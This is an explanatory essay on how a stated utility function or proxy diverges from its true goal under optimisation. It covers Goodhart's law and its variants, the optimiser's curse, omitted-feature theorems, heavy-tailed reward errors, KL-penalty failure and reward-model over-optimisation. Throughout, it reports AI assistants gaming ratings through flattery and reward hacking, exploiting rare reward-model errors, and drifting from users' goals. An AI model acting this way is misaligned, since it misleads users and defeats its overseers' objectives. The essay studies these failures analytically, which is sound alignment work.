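# How a stated utility function diverges over time from the goal an optimiser is meant to serve

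## What is the difference between a stated utility function and what an optimiser pursues?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use one to describe what a person already prefers. Engineers tend to write the function first and then build something that searches for outcomes with high numbers. An optimiser is any process that searches for actions that score highly on some objective. Examples include a neural network's training algorithm, a planning program and a company with a quarterly target.

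The true utility is what the designer or user cares about, including long-run outcomes. The stated utility function is the objective someone writes down, or fits to data, and gives to the optimiser. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The two purposes rarely match exactly, and the gap can grow. For example, a score may track what people want quite well for a week but badly over a year.

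### A rated assistant

For example, a company that runs an AI assistant might ask users to rate each conversation from one to five when it ends. One user, a student, wants to understand statistics by the day of her exam, and preferably for months afterwards. That understanding is the true utility, and the company never observes it.

The company writes down the average rating. This is a proxy, a stated objective used in place of the true utility because it is easier to measure or specify.

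Training uses far more conversations than users will ever rate, so the company fits a second model to a sample of rated conversations and trains the assistant on the ratings this model predicts for new ones. Van Roy describes a common variant in which people choose which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer. The fitted reward function gives each stretch a total reward, and the difference between the totals determines the probability that a person will choose one over the other. A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of 2 means the person picks the higher-scoring stretch about 88% of the time.

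The trained assistant pursues whatever goal its training produced. That goal may be helping people. It may also be agreeing with them or writing long, confident answers, if those correlated with high ratings in the sample.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give names to the gaps between these four things. A mismatch between the developer's intent and the written objective is misspecification. The belief that training then produces a model which satisfies the written objective they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they argue that it is false in practice even when the objective is perfect. Their argument splits the shortfall of a trained model, compared with the best possible function, into three parts:

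shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Approximation error exists because a network of finite size cannot represent every function. Estimation error comes from learning on a sample rather than on the full range of situations the system will meet. Optimisation error comes from stopping short of the best setting for that sample. Optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a model that does better in the world than the exact optimum for the sample would, although Maier and colleagues treat each part as zero or more. The total cannot be negative, and for any realistic system it will be positive.

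This is a modest claim on its own, since every trained system misses its optimum by some amount and many are still useful. The size and direction of the miss matter more, and estimation error deserves the most attention because it changes the optimiser's objective. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs but fails on unusual backgrounds, because it has learned to associate foliage with the insect class. The assistant can go wrong in the same way. If nearly all the students in the sample were right about their statistics, agreeing with them and telling them the truth would have earned the same ratings, and the data would not show which one the ratings rewarded until a student was wrong.

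An assistant could therefore flatter users for either of two reasons. Users may rate flattery highly, in which case the assistant is doing what the score rewards. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that fails its purpose. Or users might have rated a correction higher, but the assistant learned to agree anyway. The two look alike from the outside, so observers of a real case, such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery, have to work out which explanation applies. A better score would fix reward hacking, but it would do little for an assistant that learned to flatter even though the score already favoured corrections.

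### States, rewards and value

The vocabulary for outcomes that unfold over time comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A state is how things stand at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives the optimiser's action in each situation, and following it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The reward is the score for a single time step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards weighted less. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

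Reward and value are easy to confuse, so a numerical example may help. The student's exam is three weeks away, and she talks to the assistant once a week. In the first conversation, she brings a draft analysis that contains a mistake. The assistant can polish the draft or point out the mistake. The reward for each week is how well that week goes for her, in points, and all three weeks count equally.

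| The assistant's first move | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishes the draft | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Points out the mistake | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |

When the student has just learned that her analysis is wrong, she is in a state with a reward of 1 and a value of 14. When she has the polished draft instead, she is in a state with a reward of 5 and a value of 9. If her ratings follow the weekly reward, an optimiser that considers only the current conversation will polish the draft, because 5 is more than 1. An optimiser that adds up the same ratings over three weeks will point out the mistake, because 14 is more than 9. The two optimisers use the same rating scale and behave differently only because they add up the ratings over different periods.

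Value, unlike reward, depends on what happens next. Suppose the correction has an even chance of discouraging the student so much that she gives up and gains nothing in weeks two and three. The value of the corrected state then falls to 1 + ½ × 13 = 7.5, and polishing the draft becomes the better move. The two moves are equally good when her chance of carrying on is 8 in 13, about 62%. A rater can report this week's reward this week, but has to forecast the later weeks to report the value.

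Chess is a rare case in which anyone can write down the true utility. Van Roy gives a winning position a reward of 1, a losing one −1, and every other position 0 (leaving draws aside). A queen earns no reward, and it adds to the value of a position only because it makes winning more likely. Most goals outside games lack such a clear line between what people want for itself and what they want for the sake of something later.

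The definition of a goal can also leave out time. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write both the goal and the proxy as functions of a single state, which keeps their account simple. But what the student wants depends on a trajectory. To score it from one state, somebody would have to estimate that state's value, which again requires forecasting.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

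Goodhart's law is the usual name for a measure's tendency to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the money supply, which they hoped to manage. Each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the central banks had chosen.

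At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a bibliography of its research, the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper on British monetary management for that conference, which the bank published in 1976. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

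According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have reached a similar idea before Goodhart. Campbell held that the more weight decisions place on a social indicator, such as a crime figure or test score, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His evidence on police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows both effects. Some officers corrupted the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Justice itself was distorted because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. Goodhart's observation was about inference, that a relationship estimated under one set of rules may not survive a change of rules, while Campbell was describing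 how people behave when a number decides their pay or prospects.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’* examined the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for open scholarship, notes that she was writing about examination performance. She was making the fairly specific point that once everyone expects a certain class of degree, the degree becomes a worse guide to who is better than whom.

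Goodhart never claimed that all targets fail, though his sentence sounds that way outside that setting. Davies gives some counterexamples in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what it controls. The number of smallpox infections was a good target for eliminating smallpox, and central banks now mostly target inflation itself. Davies thinks the law is about proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system, and that its practical advice is to target the thing you care about. This seems right as history, but the advice needs the condition that the optimiser can't tamper with the measurement. The thermostat works well partly because it can't warm its own sensor. Davies accepts that people may still game the system even when the target is right.

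Mathematical work also contradicts the sweeping version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy's error takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. In one of their cases, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting for higher proxy scores then drives the correlation between proxy and goal towards zero, so the proxy stops being a good measure in Strathern's sense, but the expected goal keeps rising. Which form appears depends on the error and on the optimisation pressure, meaning how far the optimiser moves from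 its starting behaviour in search of a higher score. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

### Two meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean a state that an agent tries to bring about, such as a finished draft or a pass in an exam, or it can mean a measure that ranks outcomes as better or worse, such as a mark or a rating. An agent can finish once it reaches the state, but it can usually still improve on the measure.

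A stated utility function is a measure, and some optimisers use that measure whenever they act. A chess program that searches through positions and compares their scores is pursuing the score in a fairly literal sense. The assistant, by contrast, has its parameters adjusted by each predicted rating during training, and it comes to steer conversations towards certain states, such as a student who feels reassured. After release the parameters may stay fixed and the assistant may never receive another rating, but it will still steer towards reassured students. The claim that the assistant wants high ratings is therefore a guess about what it learned, and would have to be tested. If the system keeps learning while in use, the measure continues to change which states it seeks while it is steering towards them.

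This distinction is separate from the one between means and ends. The student wants to finish a problem set so that she can pass the exam, but she is trying to do both.

### How time opens the gap

The simplest way for the two utilities to diverge over time is for the stated one to omit something that matters. The rating at the end of a conversation doesn't measure whether the student can still run the analysis in spring, so an optimiser can sacrifice that ability without lowering the rating. Designers often can't avoid such omissions. Manheim points out that when outcomes arrive too late to be recorded, designers use intermediate measures whose relation to the final goal is unknown, and he gives education as his example.

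Designers who see the problem may try to fix it by rewarding things that lead to the outcome, which treats means as ends. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. Students would then probably ask many questions that get in the way of learning.

An objective that includes the exam may still discount it, giving each later week less weight until the exam hardly counts. Revising the plan can also undermine a good objective. The student and her assistant agree on Monday to do the hard problems on Friday, but on Friday they prefer the easy ones, though neither has learned anything new. Economists call this time-inconsistency.

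The objective itself can change. The company retrains its assistant on new ratings from users whom the previous version has already influenced. Maier and colleagues discuss this feedback as performativity, and the standard example is a recommendation system that changes its users' behaviour. On a smaller scale, an agent working on one long task may gradually depart from the goal its user gave it, which researchers call goal drift.

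The remaining possibility is that the optimiser learned a different goal from the start. An assistant that learned to agree with students rather than to be accurate can get excellent ratings as long as the students are right, and the difference shows only when a student is confidently wrong.

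## When does maximising a proxy lower the true utility?

An imperfect proxy can still be worth maximising. The ratings that trained the student's assistant leave out much of what she wants, but an assistant trained on them is probably more useful to her than an untrained one. Whether further optimisation starts to hurt her depends mostly on what the optimiser gives up to raise the proxy and how large the proxy's errors can get.

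### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who can't observe the goal, so allows only states of the world that score above some cutoff on the proxy. They describe four mechanisms that can break the link between the proxy and the goal.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so choosing high scores also means choosing errors that happened to raise the score. A university that admits the applicants with the best test marks gets strong students, along with some who were lucky on the day, and the group's later results will be weaker than its marks suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

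In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. An engineer who had learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading would then underestimate the damage from a storm.

The causal variant arises when somebody acts on the system and the action changes the relationship between the proxy and the true utility. An energy company might correctly work out from past wind speeds where a windmill would produce the most power, then build so many there that they slow the wind.

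The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they differ in how much they harm the goal itself.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is right on average.

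Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by one point, with even odds of being too high or too low. The highest estimate is −1 only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is +1. The highest estimate therefore averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although the option chosen is worth 0. With ten options, the average is 0.998.

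If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average overstatement is 0.85 for three equal options and about 2 for thirty, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

The overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it falls to 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

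In all these cases the curse distorts the forecast more than the decision. When every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else is known about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The decision suffers when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be around 12, and at least one of the bad actions will have a higher estimate about 90% of the time.

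Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth, and trusting noisy estimates less. For example, someone who expects actions to be worth about 0, give or take 20, should shrink an estimate of 100 from the noisy group to about 4. An estimate of 12 from the precise group barely changes, so the precise option is now chosen. But this person needs to know roughly how noisy each estimate is, and Arbital points out that a search over very many options will tend to find the places where the prior or the assumed noise is wrong.

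### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Besides any random error, a proxy that ignores something valuable is wrong in a consistent direction, which an optimiser can exploit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this.

One model represents the state of the world as a list of features. Increasing any feature takes more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The true utility rises with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. An optimiser starts from some initial state and moves through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

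If the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest value there. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to improve a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the highest-scoring one.

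Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four features to sum to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

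In a numerical example, the platform starts with 3 points each of revenue and engagement and 6 points each of diversity and well-being. No feature can fall below zero, and the optimiser treats the two features in each pair equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
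| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximising the proxy works well at first because the platform starts with too little revenue and engagement. The true utility peaks at 20 and then falls, slowly at first and then quickly. Gaining the last 0.1 or so on the proxy takes away two points of diversity and well-being.

The student's assistant faces a similar limit, since any minute of a conversation it spends on what she can do in spring leaves less time to raise her rating today.

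The theorem assumes that the features draw on the same limited resources and that the optimiser can move resources between them. An omitted feature need not fall if producing something the proxy rewards also produces that feature, or if the optimiser cannot affect it. The theorem describes only the final state, not how long the optimiser will take to reach it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy during optimisation can avoid the loss, though only under strong assumptions.

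### When is the final state worse than the starting one?

Driving a valuable feature to its minimum sounds bad, but it may still leave people better off than they were. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point with a simple example. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the cost limit is

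2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra point of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the point before. The best possible state splits the budget equally between x and y, with each at about 3.32 and a total of 6.64.

The proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives y to 0, which uses up 1 unit of the budget because 2^0 = 1. The remaining 19 units buy an x of about 4.25, since 2^4.25 is roughly 19, and the true utility is also about 4.25. Whether that is an improvement depends on the starting point:

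- From (3, 3), the true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.
- From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

The route also affects the true utility along the way. An optimiser that gives up y only when it has to will pass through (4, 2) from either start, and the true utility there is 6. Gaining the last quarter point of x then lowers y by two points. So even for the optimiser that began at (2, 2), true utility was much higher partway through than at the end. How far an optimiser gets depends on its capability, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links to the size of the harm.

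Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. If a condition that Neth calls Compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any chosen level, as long as some omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach it within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds on features, is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that an optimiser cannot keep lowering one feature forever and make up for it with the others.

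Neth's example satisfies the condition. x can't exceed about 4.32 however low y goes, because 2^4.32 is roughly 20. If y could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the optimiser would finish with a true utility of about −5.7.

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. It holds whether the optimiser starts from (3, 3) or (2, 2), but optimising from (2, 2) raises the true utility because y can't go below 0. The theorem guarantees harm only when the lower bound is low enough, which it may not be in a real case.

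Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every true utility that has a floor. If utility can't fall below 0, for example, then every state within the cost limit is better than −1, and the set of those states has no lower bound. He replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the ranking of all the states, so going from (3, 3) to the final state is still a loss, but compactness no longer holds.

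This second objection seems fair if Compactness is meant to explain proxy failure in general. It is a weaker objection to the original theorem, which was about unlimited losses, since those can't occur when utility has a floor.

Neth offers two conditions in its place. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every possible state that maximises the true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Since maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, it can't produce the best state. In the example, y is 3.32 at the best state, so the condition holds and the optimiser ends up about 2.4 points short of the best. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss, and it is also the most utility that anyone should give up to find the true utility and maximise that instead. But Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, so we can't use it to tell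 which one leads to a loss of true utility and which to a gain.

Actual Balance distinguishes the starting points (3, 3) and (2, 2). It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with this feature at its minimum has lower true utility than the start. With y at 0, the true utility is at most 4.25. This is below the 6 at (3, 3), so the condition holds there and the proxy does harm. It is above the 4 at (2, 2), so the condition fails there and the proxy does no harm.

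Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. Suppose the example has a third feature, z, with the limit still at 20, and starts from (2, 2, 2) with a true utility of 6. If only y falls to 0, x and z can rise to about 3.25 each, for a total of 6.5. The same total is possible if only z falls to 0, so neither omitted feature satisfies Actual Balance. Maximising x still lowers true utility to about 4.17, because it drives both y and z to 0 and the gain in x doesn't make up for losing both.

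Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming its conclusion, since there isn't much left to prove once we know that y will end up at its minimum and that every state with y at its minimum is worse than today. The condition is still useful because people can often judge an extreme case when they can't measure the feature. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members may be unable to score the significance of a paper, but they can be fairly sure that no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all the significant ones.

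### How the size of the errors decides the outcome

A proxy that omits nothing and is almost always right can still be harmful if its rare errors are enormous. For example, a company might use a scoring program to choose among 10,000 possible replies whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program scores each reply at its true quality, but adds 100 points to one in every thousand, regardless of quality.

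If the company keeps the top half, their average quality is about 0.75. If it keeps the top 100, the average is 0.95, because ten are errors and the other ninety are excellent. If it keeps only the top ten, all ten are errors, and their average quality is 0.5, the same as picking at random.

In a general analysis, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error, and ask what happens as one keeps a smaller and smaller share of the options with the highest M. They find that extreme errors decide the outcome, so the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. A standard example is a power law, in which doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by a fixed factor.

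The tail of the error distribution matters because even a good option may need a large error to be selected. If the bar for selection is a score of 10, a good option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a poor one worth 0 needs an error of at least 10.

If a good option has a true utility of 1 and a poor one has 0, and the proxy adds a random error to each, the effect of selecting options above a threshold depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the good option is about 15,000 times as likely as the poor one to exceed a threshold of 10. This advantage grows as the threshold rises, so harder selection keeps helping. With exponential errors that average 1, the good option is 2.7 times as likely to pass at any threshold above 1. Raising the threshold further removes the same proportion of good and poor options, so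 harder selection stops helping. With a power law in which errors twice as large are eight times rarer, the good option is only 1.4 times as likely to exceed a threshold of 10, and its advantage falls to 3% at a threshold of 100. The selected options are then hardly better than a random sample, although a lower threshold would have picked out good ones.

The goal has a tail as well, and what matters is how the two compare:

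| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The expected goal keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The expected goal rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The expected goal rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy remains an excellent guide |
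| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among the top scorers, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective an optimiser can safely be when the errors follow a power law. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, it may be counterproductive to keep fewer than about half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming because few proxies for things people care about reach a correlation of 0.99. They aren't general limits, though, since in one of the paper's examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

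El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far past recommendations shape what a user asks for next. Across the 100,000 settings they test, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Actual satisfaction is about 56,500 at the best setting, but 986 at the setting that scores highest on the designers' measure. The model is very simple, and they don't present it as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that maximising a proxy can lead to a terrible choice even when the proxy correlates fairly well with the true utility.

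### Why a penalty for change may not help

Companies that train language models on human ratings usually try to limit this problem by keeping the model close to where it started. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the student's assistant is an example of it. The optimiser maximises

expected reward − β × divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how differently the new policy behaves from the starting one. For each reply, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes it, and then average over the replies that the new policy gives. Small changes in behaviour should keep the model in the region where the fitted reward is reliable.

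Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that penalising a model's KL divergence from its base model can fail to protect true utility when the reward has a heavy tail. An optimiser can then raise the average reward by any amount, with an arbitrarily small divergence, by very rarely giving replies with extremely high rewards.

For example, say the average reward starts at 0 and the chance of a reply scoring above t is 1/t³ for large t. If a new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and gives replies that score above 1,000 the other 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10 and its divergence is about 0.15. If it instead gives replies that score above a million once in every 100,000 conversations, and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If rewards followed a bell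 curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50.

If those extreme scores come from errors in the reward, users gain almost nothing, because almost all of their conversations are the same as before and the rare exceptions are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true utility without limit if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit.

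The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, although training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues accept this but think the problem is likely under some common setups, such as a fixed cap on the divergence. Once most of a model's reward comes from rare, extreme errors, the quality of its ordinary replies can decline with little loss of reward, and the model can use the divergence the cap allows to make those errors more extreme.

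They also tested two open reward models, the larger of which had about 7 billion parameters. They looked at the rewards for tens of thousands of pieces of text, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the reward distributions resembled a bell curve, though one, from random text, was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would receive an unusually high reward. If 1% of outputs had been the best text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. That is a small gain for so large a divergence, so these two models showed no sign of the problem. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and reward models trained in other ways could behave differently.

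A designer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This works if large rewards are usually errors, but it causes trouble when large outcomes are real. In financial trading, for example, a capped reward would give a program the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true utility, but it rarely is. Flattery, for example, raises the assistant's predicted rating but makes the student less likely to learn, so the replies with the largest positive errors tend to be worse than average.

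Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the true utility. That shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, although they note that the errors in the 2023 study may have had heavier tails than those in the models they tested.

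Dependence between the goal and the error can make maximising the proxy harmful even when both follow a bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each point added to the required proxy score. With a = 1, b = 4 and no covariance, the expected goal rises by 0.2 per point. With the same variances but c = −1.5, so that better options tend to have lower errors, it falls by 0.25 per point. This can't happen when the goal varies more than the error.

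Requiring the proxy to be right on average at every level of utility doesn't help much. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy with no error for very good and very bad options, and a bell-curve error for middling ones, whose true utility lies between −1 and 1. Options with extremely high scores are then nearly always middling ones with a large positive error. As selection gets stricter, the expected utility should tend to 1, not to 0 as they conclude, because the best middling options need the smallest error to reach a given score. This is still far from the unlimited improvement that would follow if the error were independent of utility.

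When the error depends on the goal, a thinner-tailed error can also lower the goal faster, contrary to the usual advice about tails. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, the error follows a power law and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Harder selection pushes the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. Selecting harder on that proxy makes the expected goal fall without limit.

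A designer can't conclude that a reward model's scores are safe to maximise just because they follow a bell curve. The designer would also need to know which replies receive the largest errors, and this can't be determined from the scores alone.

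## Does a more capable optimiser need a more exact objective?

A proxy's errors do no harm until an optimiser finds the options they affect. A more capable optimiser will find more of these options, so it would seem to need a more exact objective, but the evidence depends on what "capable" means. In experiments so far, searching too hard for a high proxy score has often lowered the true utility. The evidence on whether larger, more knowledgeable models need a more exact objective is mixed.

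### The over-optimisation curve

To see when a proxy starts to diverge from the true utility, researchers need to know the true utility, and paying people to judge enough replies is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

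The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

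If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies, and returns to its starting value when d reaches 5. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the optimiser could push further against them before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

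The size of the model being optimised mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews other results, which are mixed. More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, but in one comparison a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

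Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a reply. This is some evidence that larger models learn what people meant more accurately.

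All this leaves open how much data a proxy needs before an optimiser can push it to a given divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. The largest possible improvement in true quality is roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), more optimisation can't help. Each extra unit of useful divergence therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If p is 1, doubling the improvement that 400 comparisons allow would take about 26 billion.

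Tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better. Even under plain log M, doubling the improvement would require squaring the number of comparisons. Returns to data fell steeply even though the proxies could generalise from one prompt to another, which the theory does not allow for.

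These experiments are limited because they use another model's scores to represent what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels people give and what they intend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Why the true reward turns downwards

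*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases fastest. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

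As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and the policy is away from the edge of the solid, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. At the edge, the optimiser has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, but moving that way may lower the true reward.

For example, let x be the change in how often the student's assistant encourages her, and y the change in how often it sets practice problems, both measured from the starting policy. Her ratings reflect only encouragement, so the proxy is x, but her true utility is x + y. The angle between the proxy and her true utility is 45°. Conversation length is limited, so 2x + y ≤ 8, and y can't fall below −4.

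The optimiser first raises x to 4 and leaves y alone, which raises her true utility from 0 to 4. It then reaches the edge, where each further point of encouragement lowers practice by two points. When it stops at x = 6 and y = −4, her true utility is only 2. If practice mattered a quarter as much, so that her true utility were x + y/4, the angle would be 14° and her utility would keep rising along the edge, to 5. Her utility falls along the edge only when the angle is more than about 27°.

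A stronger optimiser generally needs a more exact objective because it gets further along the edge and meets more corners, and at each one its path may turn against the true reward. A smaller angle between the stated reward and the true reward makes that less likely.

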